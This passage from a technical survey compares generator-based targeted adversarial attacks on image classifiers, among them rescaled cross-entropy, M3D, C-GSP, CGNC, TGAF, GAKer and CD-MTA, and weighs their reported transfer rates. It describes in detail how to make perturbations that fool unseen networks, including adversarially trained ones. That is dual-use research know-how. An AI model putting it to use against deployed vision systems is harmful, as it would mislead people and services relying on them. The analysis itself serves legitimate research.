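With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient fades quickly as the target's logit pulls ahead of the rival's. If the target leads by a margin $m$, the rival's probability is $1/(1+e^m)$. At a margin of 10 this is about 0.00005, and so is the size of the gradient with respect to each logit. Dividing both logits by 5 before the softmax reduces the margin to 2, which raises the rival's probability to 0.119. The division also multiplies the gradient by one fifth, so its size is 0.024, about 500 times as large as before. The attack therefore keeps widening the original margin long after plain cross-entropy has stopped.

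The size of the gradient cannot be the full explanation, though, because the iterative attacks use only its sign, and TTP's generator trains with Adam, which rescales small gradients. For a generator, the more important effect of dividing the logits is probably to change how much each image in a batch contributes to the update. Suppose the surrogate gives one perturbed image a margin of 10 and another a margin of 0. With plain cross-entropy, the second image's gradient is about 11,000 times as large as the first's, so the generator learns almost nothing more from images it has already pushed across the surrogate's boundary. Dividing the logits by 5 reduces the ratio to about 4, so the generator keeps learning from those images. This matters because an image that has only just crossed the surrogate's boundary may not have crossed the victim's.

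Rescaling also changes the gradient's direction. With a large divisor $T$, all 1,000 classes get nearly equal weight, the other classes' contributions roughly cancel, and the gradient points along $W_t$, as it does for the logit loss. *Logit Margin Matters* confirms this link for 300-step iterative attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, where the targeted success rate was 72.3% at $T = 100$ and 71.8% for the logit loss. The rate was 19.5% at $T = 0.5$, 42.7% for plain cross-entropy and 77.8% at $T = 5$.

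Rescaling helps more when the surrogate ranks the target class lower for the image. When the target was the class ranked second, plain cross-entropy reached a success rate of 77.4% and the version divided by 5 reached 91.3%. When it was the class ranked last, the rates were 7.0% and 58.8%. Rescaling does not make up for a poor surrogate, however. From VGG16 to DenseNet-121, no value of $T$ gave a rate above 15%.

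These results also count against the second prediction. TTP's loss penalises outputs that are more confident than those for real parachutes. Rescaled cross-entropy has no such limit, and it transferred about ten points better. The reported results include success rates but no margins for the generators, so it is only inferred from the loss that rescaled cross-entropy pushed confidence past that of real parachutes. Still, if victim networks were responding to resemblance to real outputs, it is hard to see why removing the limit would help this much.

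The angle loss is more awkward still for the claim that boundary information prevents transfer. It minimises the angle between the perturbed image's features and $W_t$:

$$L = -\frac{W_t^\top \phi}{\lVert W_t \rVert\, \lVert \phi \rVert}$$

The method takes only one piece of information about the target class from the surrogate, the classification layer's weight vector $W_t$. This vector is highly specific to the surrogate's decision boundary, yet the method gave the best average in the table. A defender of matching could fairly argue that $W_t$ is itself a summary of typical parachute features, because the surrogate learned it from all its parachute photographs. But the useful summary would then be in the classification layer, which attackers should avoid according to the matching account.

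The experiment is limited because all four victims are convolutional networks, two are close relatives of the surrogate, and *Logit Margin Matters* trained generators on ResNet-50 only. In its iterative tests, the angle loss's success rate fell to around 0.5% on VGG16, and the paper does not establish why. Rescaling the logits still helped when the generators were trained on paintings. They averaged 87.4% on the four victims with the logits divided by 5, and 77.5% with TTP's loss.

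### Surrogates trained to disagree

Zhao, Chu and colleagues keep plain cross-entropy and change the surrogate. Their starting point is a bound on how often an attack fails on an unseen victim $h_b$. Let $h_s$ be the surrogate, let $f_t$ be a function that labels every image "parachute", and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all classifiers that do well on the ordinary task. With $\mathcal{E}$ for the disagreement between two functions on the perturbed images, and a hat for its estimate from a sample,

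$$\mathcal{E}(h_b, f_t) \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal{E}}(h_s, f_t) + \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \hat{\mathcal{E}}(h, h') + \Omega$$

The victim's disagreement with "parachute" is at most the surrogate's disagreement with "parachute" plus the disagreement between surrogate and victim. The attacker does not know the victim, so the attacker replaces the disagreement between surrogate and victim with the largest disagreement between any two good classifiers. $\Omega$ is a minor term for the error of estimating from a sample. Most attacks reduce only the surrogate's disagreement with "parachute", and the proposal is to reduce the largest disagreement between classifiers as well.

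The M3D method starts with two copies of a pretrained network and trains them together with the generator instead of keeping them frozen as surrogates.

1. Perturb a batch of images with the generator, smoothing and clipping as TTP does.
2. Update the generator so that both surrogates call the perturbed images "parachute" and their outputs agree.
3. Update the two surrogates so that they still classify the clean images correctly but their outputs on the perturbed images differ as much as possible.

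The discrepancy between the two surrogates is the sum of the absolute differences between their outputs. If one surrogate gives a perturbed dog (0.1, 0.9) for "dog" and "parachute" and the other gives (0.5, 0.5), the discrepancy is 0.8. The surrogates are trained to increase this discrepancy on perturbed images without doing worse on clean photographs. A pattern that only one particular ResNet-50 classifies as a parachute should soon disappear during this training.

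An ablation from ResNet-50 shows how much each change contributes. The last column is a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images.

| Surrogates | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | WideResNet-50-2 | Stylised ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 71.3% | 81.7% | 78.4% | 78.9% | 24.2% |
| Two, trainable | 76.9% | 85.1% | 79.5% | 80.2% | 31.5% |
| Two, trained to disagree | 92.4% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 65.4% |

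A second surrogate adds little unless the two are made to disagree, which adds a great deal. Among the generator papers, this comparison isolates a single cause most clearly, because the last two rows differ only in the discrepancy term. The gain is larger still from weak surrogates. From VGG19 to ResNet-50, M3D reached 81.9%, compared with 45.9% for TTP.

The bound explains less about transfer than the ablation does. $\mathcal{H}$ contains every classifier that does well on clean images, and some of these classify perturbed images very differently. One is a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images with their correct labels. It classifies 72.1% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so it belongs in $\mathcal{H}$. But it gave the target label to only 0.85% of M3D's images, while the ordinary ResNet-50 gave it to 98.3%. The two networks therefore disagree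 on at least 97% of the images, and the bound allows a failure rate of about 99% on DenseNet-121, where the actual rate was 5.6%. In practice, M3D looks for disagreement only among close variants of one pretrained network, and the theory doesn't explain why these variants should stand in for DenseNet-121.

Zhao, Chu and colleagues also tested classifiers on the scaled-up perturbations without the photographs. DenseNet-121 assigned the target class to 53.7% of the perturbations that M3D's generator made using ResNet-50, and to 34.0% of TTP's. The two methods had similar error rates on complete images, so the discrepancy term mostly affects which class the misclassified images are assigned to. It seems to do this by making the perturbation look more like the target class to other networks.

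With ResNet-50 as the source model, M3D and the angle loss both average 93.6% success on the four ordinary victims, although M3D changes the surrogates and the angle loss changes only the loss function. One possible reason is that both keep the gradient from vanishing. M3D does this by continually updating its surrogates to counter the generator, so cross-entropy never settles at zero. Another possible reason is that both methods already succeed on most images, which leaves little room for a difference to show. Training M3D with rescaled logits from VGG19, where there is more room to improve, would help decide between these explanations. If the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, they probably have a common source.

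### Four surrogates of one family

An attacker can also get diversity from networks that already exist. Besides the four ResNets, Naseer and colleagues used four VGGs or four DenseNets at once. Success on ResNet-50 rose from 45.9% with one VGG to 71.7% with four, and from 68.7% with one DenseNet to 88.8% with four. The four ResNets reached 90.4% on VGG19, close to the 92.4% M3D reached with two copies of ResNet-50.

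Four networks with different depths and separate training runs make different mistakes, as the example of the snowmobile's blades and pine trees suggested, while two copies trained to disagree must develop such differences during training. Both results fit the view that a generator overfits a single surrogate. They provide little evidence about matching distributions, since M3D does not use it.

Transfer also depends on how similar the surrogate and victim are. TTP transferred better from ResNet-152 to ResNet-50 than to the smaller ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 is easier to fool. Naseer and colleagues found the same pattern in other network families, where success fell as the difference in size grew.

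### Patterns, easy photographs and better surrogates

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks with Pattern Injection*, locate the cause in style. They draw a causal graph in which an image $x$ has two independent causes, its content and its style $s$. Only the content should determine the class $y$, but a network also learns which styles go with which class:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, s)$$

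An attacker can therefore raise the probability of "parachute" by giving the image the style of parachute photographs. Their generator has a layer for this. It normalises each channel of its own features to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies a scale $\gamma_t$ and a shift $\beta_t$ taken from the features of target photographs:

$$\mathrm{AdaCN}(X) = \gamma_t \left( \frac{X - \mu(X)}{\sigma(X)} \right) + \beta_t$$

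A second module adapts the generator's filters to each input image by adding a weighted mix of learned filters to the fixed filter. The weights depend on the image. Feng and colleagues report that their attack transfers better than ten earlier attacks in tests against 13 models.

That improvement is hard to attribute to style. Training still uses all three parts of TTP's loss. During the attack, the layer uses running averages of $\gamma_t$ and $\beta_t$, which are constants for a given target class. A normalisation layer that learned its own scale and shift could compute the same function, so any benefit from the target photographs must come from how they affect training. The causal graph also describes only one network, and the style can transfer only if the victim has learned the same association between style and class.

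The stylised victims offer some evidence that this condition matters. TTP's images from ResNet-50 reached 87.4% on a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised photographs, but only 30.2% on one trained on stylised photographs alone, which had little reason to learn the usual texture of parachute photographs. However, M3D reached 65.4% on that same network, so this evidence is limited. Either M3D's perturbations contain more than texture, or the stylised network still uses some texture.

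Gao, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability*, find that networks trained on the same data behave more consistently where a class has many training examples close together than where it has few. They argue that a perturbation should therefore aim for these dense regions, which contain the easily classified photographs, rather than for the whole class. With a loss like TTP's, dropping the hard photograph from the example with two parachute photographs raises the output that the generator aims for from roughly 0.8 or 0.9 for "parachute" to 0.98. Aiming for easy samples thus trains the generator towards higher confidence than matching the whole class does, and rescaled cross-entropy pushes in the same direction.

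Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, combine learning the target's distribution with "random perturbation dropping", which diversifies the adversarial images used in training. They report 95.13% from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, a pair on which generators have usually done poorly, but that figure is for the two techniques together. Wu, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks with Model Self-Enhancement*, attribute poor transfer to perturbations overfitting a surrogate that itself generalises only moderately well. They therefore propose improving the surrogate before attacking it. *RaPA* found similar overfitting in iterative attacks.

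In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues also conclude that M3D transfers better because training with two surrogates keeps the generator from overfitting to one. M3D's average success rate was 46.8%, against 29.9% for TTP. Its relative lead was largest on ViT, the transformer, at 32.5% to 8.0%, compared with 89.2% to 71.8% on VGG-16. One would expect this if overfitting were the problem, since ViT's design differs most from the surrogates'. The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the second surrogate, though, because M3D also differs from TTP in its loss and training data.

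Wang and colleagues also credit TTP's neighbourhood term for the method's better results on victims that resemble the surrogate. That inference is weak, since nearly every transfer attack does better on networks similar to the surrogate, including attacks with no such term.

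## One generator for many target classes

Each generator described so far targets one class, which the attacker chooses before training. In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) calculated what it would take to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes this way. An older generator has 7.84 million parameters and trains for 120,000 steps, so 1,000 of them would need 7.84 billion parameters and 120 million steps. Their network takes the target class as an input, so it can cover every class with about 10 million parameters and 280,000 steps.

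This is class conditioning, and a generator that uses it is a multi-target generator. It receives an image $x$ and a description of a target class $c$, and it returns a perturbation $G_\theta(x, c)$. During training each image gets a random target from a set of classes $\mathcal{C}$, and the frozen surrogate $f$ scores the result against that target:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; c \sim \mathcal{C}}\ \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x + G_\theta(x, c)),\ c\big)$$

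After training, the same dog photograph gets one perturbation for "parachute" and another for "goose".

### What the generator receives

The simplest description of a class is a one-hot vector, a list of 1,000 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in the target's position. It carries the same information as the "class index" some papers use, and nothing about the class itself. Any two of these vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so "sea lion" is as far from "barometer" as from any other class. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a weight matrix picks out one column of the matrix, so in practice the generator learns a table with one column of numbers per class, entirely from the surrogate's gradients.

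Han and colleagues tried two ways of combining the one-hot vector for the target class with the image. One stacks the vector onto the image's feature map as 1,000 extra channels. The other uses a small network to turn it into a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each existing channel. When one generator covered all 1,000 classes, both methods made the surrogate network predict the target class for more than 98% of images. The attacks transferred well only within a family of networks. Their success rate reached 66.8% from VGG16 to VGG19 but never exceeded 7.7% between VGG networks and ResNets.

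They suspect that ImageNet has too many classes for targeted transfer between network families. But their single-target generators also stayed below 1% targeted success from VGG16 to two ResNets, so sharing one generator among 1,000 classes cannot be the main cause of the poor transfer. They also used an unusual perturbation budget, which limits the root-mean-square change across pixel values to 10, so single values could change by far more than 16.

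### C-GSP and the smooth budget

C-GSP, introduced by Yang, Dong and colleagues in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2022), was the first multi-target generator with substantial transfer between network families on ImageNet. A small mapping network turns a one-hot vector for the target class into a shorter list of numbers, which the generator copies to every position of the image's feature map as extra channels. The remaining layers then process image and class together. The loss is plain cross-entropy.

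C-GSP also changes how the generator respects the perturbation budget. Instead of clipping, it passes the generator's raw output $o$ through a function that levels off at the budget:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \tanh(o)$$

With a budget of 16, a raw output of 1 becomes a change of 12.2, and a raw output of 3 becomes 15.9. The slope at those points is 42% and 1% of the slope at zero, so a value near the edge of the budget still passes back a little gradient, whereas a clipped value passes back none. In Yang and colleagues' test with single-target generators, using this smooth limit instead of clipping raised the targeted success rate by 4.4 to 12.9 percentage points on five victim networks.

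The main test used the 1,000 images of the 2017 competition and eight target classes, for 8,000 attacks per victim network. One C-GSP generator trained against Inception-v3 had an average success rate of 51.1% on six normally trained victims and 36.4% on three adversarially trained ones, which had learned from perturbed images with their correct labels. Eight separate Cross-Domain Attack generators averaged 45.1% on the normally trained victims. They reached at most 5.1% on the adversarially trained ones, with a smoothing filter added after training.

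The large gap on adversarially trained victims probably comes mostly from smoothing during training, with little contribution from class conditioning. C-GSP applies the smoothing filter while the generator trains, so the generator learns patterns that still work after smoothing. When Yang and colleagues made only this change to single-target generators, success on the three victims rose by 24 to 33 points.

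The perturbations were also fed to classifiers without the photographs, after being stretched to the full range of pixel values. Perturbations made with Inception-v3 gave the target class an average confidence of 0.46 on a DenseNet, 0.44 on Inception-v4 and 0.35 on ResNet-152. The average confidence for the momentum attack was below 0.01. So a generator that receives only a one-hot vector can produce patterns that other networks recognise as the class, and it must have learned them through the surrogate.

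### CGNC and descriptions in words

*CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the one-hot vector with a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a phrase. The embedding comes from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar lists. For the target "sea lion", the attacker passes "a photo of a sea lion" through CLIP's text network and gets 512 numbers. Unlike one-hot vectors, the lists for related classes tend to be similar.

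Their method, CGNC, uses the embedding in two places. A few layers first compress the 512 numbers to 16, and the generator adds these to the image's features at several depths while it shrinks the image. While it enlarges the image again, cross-attention layers bring in the full embedding $e$. They compute queries $Q$ from the image features $z$, and keys $K$ and values $V$ from the embedding:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V, \qquad Q = zW_q,\; K = eW_k,\; V = eW_v$$

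Cross-attention normally lets each part of an image weight many items differently, such as the words of a sentence. Here the whole phrase is one vector. If each image attends only to its own phrase, the softmax runs over a single item and always gives 1, so every query gets the same output, $eW_v$. The layer is then another way to pass the class to the generator, and does not match parts of the image to parts of the description.

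In the eight-class test, CGNC averaged 52.8% on the six normally trained victims with Inception-v3 as the source network and 58.4% with ResNet-152. Fang and colleagues report that it led C-GSP by 10.1 and 17.9 points, but the Inception-v3 lead shrinks to 1.7 points if the originally published C-GSP figures are used. Their table keeps those figures for four victims but has much lower ones for Inception-v4 (46.6% instead of 66.9%) and Inception-ResNet-v2 (36.7% instead of 66.6%). One of the four unchanged figures also seems to belong to a different network, since Yang and colleagues tested DenseNet-201 and the column is for DenseNet-121.

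A larger test on all 50,000 validation images avoids this mixture, because all its C-GSP figures seem to come from a new run. In this test, CGNC led C-GSP by 9.8 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and by 19.7 points with ResNet-152. But the new C-GSP generator may have been weaker than the old one, since the one trained on Inception-v3 reached only 84.3% on that network, compared with 93.4% in the original test.

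An attacker who needs only one target class can fine-tune the finished CGNC generator on it for five more passes over ImageNet. Fang and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning helped some classes and hurt others, which they attributed to perturbations concentrating in a few regions of the image. They therefore set random square patches, about a fifth of the perturbation in total, to zero during fine-tuning, so that the rest had to be effective without them. With Inception-v3 as the source network, the average success rate over the eight classes rose from 52.8% to 60.5% with plain fine-tuning and to 70.0% with the patches. With ResNet-152 it rose from 58.4% to 62.4% and 68.8%, so for both networks the patches added more than plain fine-tuning had.

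### TGAF and descriptions with a layout

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* that describing a class to the generator with a one-dimensional list of numbers loses the class's spatial structure, such as where a barometer's pointer sits on its dial. Their method, TGAF, instead gives the generator four 64-by-64 grids of numbers, in effect a compressed picture of the class. The grids are the internal result of running the class name through Stable Diffusion 2, a network that synthesises pictures from text.

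A convolution and a pooling step fit the grids to the size of the image's feature map, which is a quarter of the image's width and height. The generator joins the two and passes them through attention layers, which now match the image's features to a description with many positions. TGAF also removes parts of the perturbation, but it does so throughout training. It cuts the perturbation into nine blocks of irregular size and sets two random ones to zero at each step. This sometimes erases a pattern that appears only once in the image, so training pushes the generator to repeat patterns elsewhere.

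Liu, Peng and colleagues base the two changes on two factors that they think decide transfer. Feature quality is how complete the planted features are, and feature quantity is how much of the image they cover. The grids are meant to improve quality, and the blocks are meant to increase quantity. Their evidence for these factors consists of examples. When they covered the buttons on a photograph of a trench coat, the classifier changed its answer to "lab coat", and when they added more sea lion patterns to a picture, the probability of "sea lion" rose. They also show perturbations from C-GSP and CGNC in which a barometer has no pointer or figs appear only near the edges. They give no numerical score for either factor, so nobody can check whether perturbations that score higher also transfer better.

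The table gives averages over the six normally trained victims in the eight-class test.

| Attack | Target class given as | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP, original figures | One-hot vector | 51.1% | 47.0% |
| C-GSP, figures in the CGNC paper | One-hot vector | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| CGNC | Text embedding | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| TGAF | Grids from Stable Diffusion 2 | 68.9% | 64.3% |
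| CGNC, fine-tuned to each class | Text embedding | 70.0% | 68.8% |

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, one TGAF generator comes within about a point of eight generators that were each fine-tuned to one class. The ablations suggest that the grids account for less than half of TGAF's lead over CGNC. When Liu, Peng and colleagues replaced only the grids with CLIP's text embedding, the average was 62.6%, still 9.8 points above CGNC. The grids added another 6.3 points. Replacing TGAF's way of removing patches with CGNC's lowered the average to 59.7%. From ResNet-152, TGAF without block removal and TGAF with the text embedding both reached 60.0%, so neither the grids nor block removal alone did much better than CGNC.

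### How success falls as classes are added

Yang and colleagues trained C-GSP generators for 10 to 200 classes and found that attack success held up at first but fell as the number of classes grew. They attribute the drop to the limited capacity of a single generator, so they split the 1,000 classes among 20 generators with 50 classes each.

The split matters too, because a generator learned more slowly and transferred worse when its classes resembled each other. To measure resemblance, they use the weights with which the surrogate's last layer computes each class's logit. They then draw groups with a determinantal point process, a random procedure that favours varied groups. It picks a group $S$ with a probability proportional to the determinant of the table of similarities between its members:

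$$P(S) \propto \det(L_S)$$

For a group of two classes with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$. Two breeds of dog with a similarity of 0.9 get 0.19, and a dog and a parachute with a similarity of 0.1 get 0.99, so the procedure is about five times as likely to group the second pair. *Any Target Can be Offense* (2024) also reports better results when the training classes differ strongly from each other. Part of the difficulty with similar classes may come from the victim network, which can easily classify an image perturbed toward one breed of dog as another breed, however good the generator is.

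With a random target from all 1,000 classes for each image, the 20 generators averaged 29.1% from Inception-v3 on the six victims, compared with 51.1% for one generator with eight classes. The eight classes were probably easier targets than the average class, and that alone could account for much of the drop. Iterative attacks, which use no generator, also did worse with all 1,000 classes. The logit attack fell from 3.2% to 2.0% and the attack with diverse inputs from 2.4% to 1.3%. These relative losses are about as large as C-GSP's, but the iterative rates are so low that this is only a rough comparison.

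CGNC's success rate also falls as classes are added, but with Inception-v3 as the source network it falls more slowly than C-GSP's. Fang and colleagues report that with 200 classes in one generator and ResNet-152 as the source, CGNC's success rate was 14.7 points higher than C-GSP's. They estimate that five CGNC generators with 200 classes each would do about as well as 20 C-GSP generators with 50 each.

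Less training per class would produce the same decline as limited capacity, the usual explanation. CGNC trains for ten passes over ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. With the same number of passes, each class is the target for about 1.5 million images when there are eight classes and 60,000 when there are 200. The amount of training matters. When Fang and colleagues used a quarter of the training images with eight classes, CGNC fell from 58.4% to 37.9% and C-GSP from 40.5% to 25.7%. Training a 200-class generator 25 times as long would equalize the training per class and show how much of the decline remains.

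On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, sharing a generator between targets improved transfer. Han and colleagues trained single-target and multi-target generators for the same number of steps against a 32-layer ResNet. On VGG16, the multi-target generator reached 67.7%, against 58.7% for the single-target ones. They conjecture that competition between the targets makes the generator learn more general features.

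Some evidence does favour capacity. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Flow*, also attribute the weak transfer of earlier multi-target attacks to limited capacity, and they build their generator from a pretrained image diffusion model. One such generator averaged 74.0% from Inception-v3 in the eight-class test. Fine-tuning it to each class, with random patches removed as in CGNC, added only 2.8 points, compared with 17.2 for CGNC, so the stronger generator had apparently lost little by serving eight classes. But pretraining had also taught it a great deal about what things look like, so these results cannot separate the effect of size from that of prior knowledge.

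### Whether the meaning of the label helps

A text embedding could help by adding information about the class that the surrogate's gradients do not supply, or by making training easier. The first explanation is weaker for a fixed list of classes, because a network that receives one-hot vectors learns its own numbers for each class and could learn the same ones that CLIP provides. The loss also measures only how the surrogate responds, so knowledge from CLIP can guide training but is never tested directly.

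In one case, text embeddings contain less information than one-hot vectors. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, which have different one-hot vectors but get the same text embedding if the attacker uses the names unchanged. The generator's input then doesn't indicate which of the two to imitate.

Fang and colleagues ran ablations that allow a more direct comparison, replacing the text embedding with a one-hot vector both with and without the cross-attention layers. The figures are averages over four victim networks (VGG-16, GoogleNet, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-201), with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

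| Target class given as | Without cross-attention | With cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot vector | 57.4% | 54.7% |
| Text embedding | 59.2% | 65.4% |

The text added less than two points without cross-attention and nearly eleven with it, partly because cross-attention made the one-hot version worse. So the benefit depends on how the description enters the network. Another ablation supports this. When Fang and colleagues removed the layers that compress the embedding to 16 numbers, the average fell to 53.2%, below every version in the table, although the generator then received the full embedding.

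C-GSP's published average on these four victims was 47.4%. The version of CGNC without text or cross-attention scored ten points higher, which is more than half of CGNC's total lead. Fang and colleagues also train on altered copies of each image, feed the class in at several depths and use a learning rate ten times as high, and any of these changes could explain the ten-point gain.

To test whether CGNC uses the meaning of its text embeddings, one could train it with each class's embedding replaced by a fixed random list of 512 numbers or by the embedding of another class. If success stayed near 65%, the generator would be using the embedding only as a label. The meaning has a clearer role when the attacker targets a class that was missing from training, because the generator has never learned what that class's one-hot vector stands for. Some generators use an example image of the target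 class for the same purpose, including one described by Wang and colleagues that injects the image's content.

### What the attacker now has

Besides a surrogate and some images, CGNC's attacker has CLIP, which was trained on captioned photographs. The attacker needs only one list of numbers per class from CLIP's text network. That network processes no pictures during the attack, but the photographs used to train CLIP shaped its lists, including the one for "sea lion". Fang and colleagues count it as an advantage over TTP that CGNC can train without photographs of the target class. This is true of the generator's training, but CLIP's training included many such photographs.

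TGAF's attacker has even more resources, because Stable Diffusion 2 can generate images of the target class. The comparison with C-GSP or the logit attack is therefore between attackers with different resources. A fairer test would give the logit attack CLIP's image network as a second surrogate, since extra surrogates already help iterative attacks considerably. CLIP's advantage might also be larger against a victim trained on similar data, such as captioned images from the web, than against the ImageNet classifiers in these tests.

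## Target classes the generator was never trained on

A multi-target generator covers only the classes it was trained on, and an attacker may want a different one. Let $\mathcal{C}_G$ be the classes the generator was trained to target, $\mathcal{C}_S$ the classes on the surrogate's label list, and $\mathcal{C}_V$ the classes on the victim's. The victim can only output classes from its own list, so every possible target is in $\mathcal{C}_V$. An unseen target class is one in $\mathcal{C}_V$ but not in $\mathcal{C}_G$.

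Papers use "unseen" and "unknown" for three different situations:

- A held-out class is missing from $\mathcal{C}_G$ but present in $\mathcal{C}_S$. The generator might train on 200 ImageNet classes, for example, while the surrogate learned all 1,000.
- A surrogate-unknown class is missing from both $\mathcal{C}_G$ and $\mathcal{C}_S$, so the surrogate has no output for it.
- A cross-dataset class belongs to a victim that trained on another dataset, where both the labels and the photographs differ. It is often surrogate-unknown as well, but not always. CIFAR-10 has the class "dog", and ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog.

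A generator that takes the target class as a one-hot label fails on held-out classes, classes unknown to the surrogate, and classes from other datasets. Each class has its own column of input weights, which training adjusts only if that class occurs as a target, so a held-out class keeps its random initial weights. *Any Target Can be Offense* trained C-GSP on 200 ImageNet classes against ResNet-50 and tested it on the other 800. It succeeded on 0.04% to 0.15% of images, about as often as guessing among 1,000 classes. Training cannot include a class unknown to the surrogate, because the cross-entropy loss needs the surrogate's probability for that class. Across datasets, the same label can mean different classes. Counting from zero, position 5 stands for "electric ray" in ImageNet and "dog" in CIFAR-10.

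CGNC does poorly on classes it was never trained on, although it should have an advantage because text embeddings exist for any class name. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) trained it on the same 200 classes and measured a 2.1% success rate on the other 800, from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. That is about twenty times the guessing rate, so a little of the label's meaning does carry over, but it is useless as an attack. Undertraining may explain part of the failure. The paper reports that every method used 65,000 image pairs per pass. Over CGNC's ten passes, each class would be the target about 3,250 times, compared with about 60,000 times using all of ImageNet's images.

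### Giving the generator a picture

The alternative is to replace the label with an example image $x_t$, such as a photograph of a parachute. This also changes what the generator learns to do. With $x'$ for the perturbed image after clipping, the two training problems are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{label:}\quad & \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,c}\ \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),\ c\big) \\
\text{example image:}\quad & \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,x_t}\ \big[1 - \cos\big(f_l(x'),\ f_l(x_t)\big)\big]
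\end{aligned}$$

The second problem does not include the class $c$, which is used only when the experimenter checks whether the victim gives the perturbed image the label of $x_t$.

The generator now has to copy the features of one picture, including those unrelated to its class. Suppose a layer has three channels, which respond to canopies, cords and water, and the example shows a parachute over a lake, with features (3, 2, 2). A perturbed image of a dog with features (3, 2, 0) matches the example in both parachute features. But its cosine similarity to the example is 0.87, so the loss is still 0.13, and it reaches zero only if the perturbation also adds the water feature.

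Iterative attacks could imitate a target class without being trained on it long before generators could. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that the feature-matching attack of Sabour and colleagues needs a target image and a layer but no target label. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar method that moves an image's features towards those of any chosen picture, or towards any chosen set of feature values. These attacks work on one image at a time, whereas a generator has to learn a single way of copying features that works for all pictures.

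### GAKer

GAKer, the attack in *Any Target Can be Offense*, was the first generator built for unseen classes. It works as follows.

1. Run the example image through the surrogate without its classification layer. This gives a feature vector.
2. Pass the vector through two linear layers, and then through one more layer for each block of the generator to fit it to that block's size.
3. Combine the result with the clean image's features in every block. The paper calls this "latent infection".
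4. Clip the generator's output to the budget around the clean image.

The loss has two terms. With $F$ for the surrogate without its classification layer and $D$ for one minus the cosine similarity, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(F(x'),\, F(x_t)\big) + 0.5\, D\big(F(x' - x),\, F(x_t)\big)$$

The second term runs the perturbation through the surrogate without the photograph and asks that it, too, have the example's features.

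A greedy search chose the 200 training classes by repeatedly adding the class least similar, on average, to those already chosen. Compared with choosing classes at random, this raised success on the trained classes by 16.5 points for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152. The training images were the 325 photographs from each class that were easiest for a classifier.

### The Semantic Injection Module

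Giving a generator an example image of the target does not by itself let it attack classes it was never trained on. *AIM* (2025) uses a Semantic Injection Module to feed an additional "guide" image of the target into the generator, but it trained and tested its generators on the same three classes, so its results only measure transfer between networks. It reports an average success rate of 24.4% on three transformers, against 5.9% for TTP, the best earlier method, and calls this the first successful attack on transformers.

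That claim depends on a weak baseline. *Any Target Can be Offense* measured 44.1% for TTP from DenseNet-121 to ViT, with ten other target classes. In the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the module averaged 23.2%, below TTP. It did better than TTP on ViT (12.2% against 8.0%) and much worse on VGG-16 (51.6% against 71.8%). Wang and colleagues list the target's semantic information among the things that help generators, but their averages do not support this.

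### CD-MTA

Gonçalves and colleagues think GAKer's success on held-out classes comes largely from its surrogate. During the attack, GAKer processes the example image with a surrogate that was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the 800 supposedly unknown ones. Their own method, the Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA), uses no surrogate at attack time. A single trainable encoder in the generator processes both the clean image and the example.

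The feature injection module then merges the two sets of features. Like the pattern-injection layer of Feng and colleagues, it normalises the clean image's features, then scales and shifts them, but it uses small convolutions to compute a separate scale and shift for each position from the example's features. A wheel in the lower left of the example therefore changes the lower left of the perturbed image.

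Gonçalves and colleagues train with two losses, neither of which uses a class label. The feature loss is the cosine distance from above, at a middle layer of the surrogate. The feature reconstruction loss is the same distance measured with the generator's own encoder $E$, so that the encoder can recover the example's features from the perturbed image:

$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\big[1 - \cos\big(f_l(x'), f_l(x_t)\big)\big] + \big[1 - \cos\big(E(x'), E(x_t)\big)\big]$$

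The reconstruction loss updates only the layers after the encoder. Used alone on ImageNet, it gave success rates below 1% on every victim, presumably because the encoder and decoder can share a code that no classifier responds to. Adding it to the feature loss made little difference on convolutional victims but raised success from 4.1% to 8.9% for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to ViT.

In ResNet-50, the feature loss worked best at any of the layers with 14 by 14 positions. It did worse at layers closer to the input, at the last block and at the logits. FDA's best layer in ResNet-50 has the same resolution.

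CD-MTA compares feature maps position by position, which Gao and colleagues said wastes the perturbation budget. Gonçalves and colleagues answer that their generator receives the example's layout and can align the perturbation with it. The comparison still wastes budget, but the alignment gives the generator a consistent rule to learn.

### Trained and unseen classes on ImageNet

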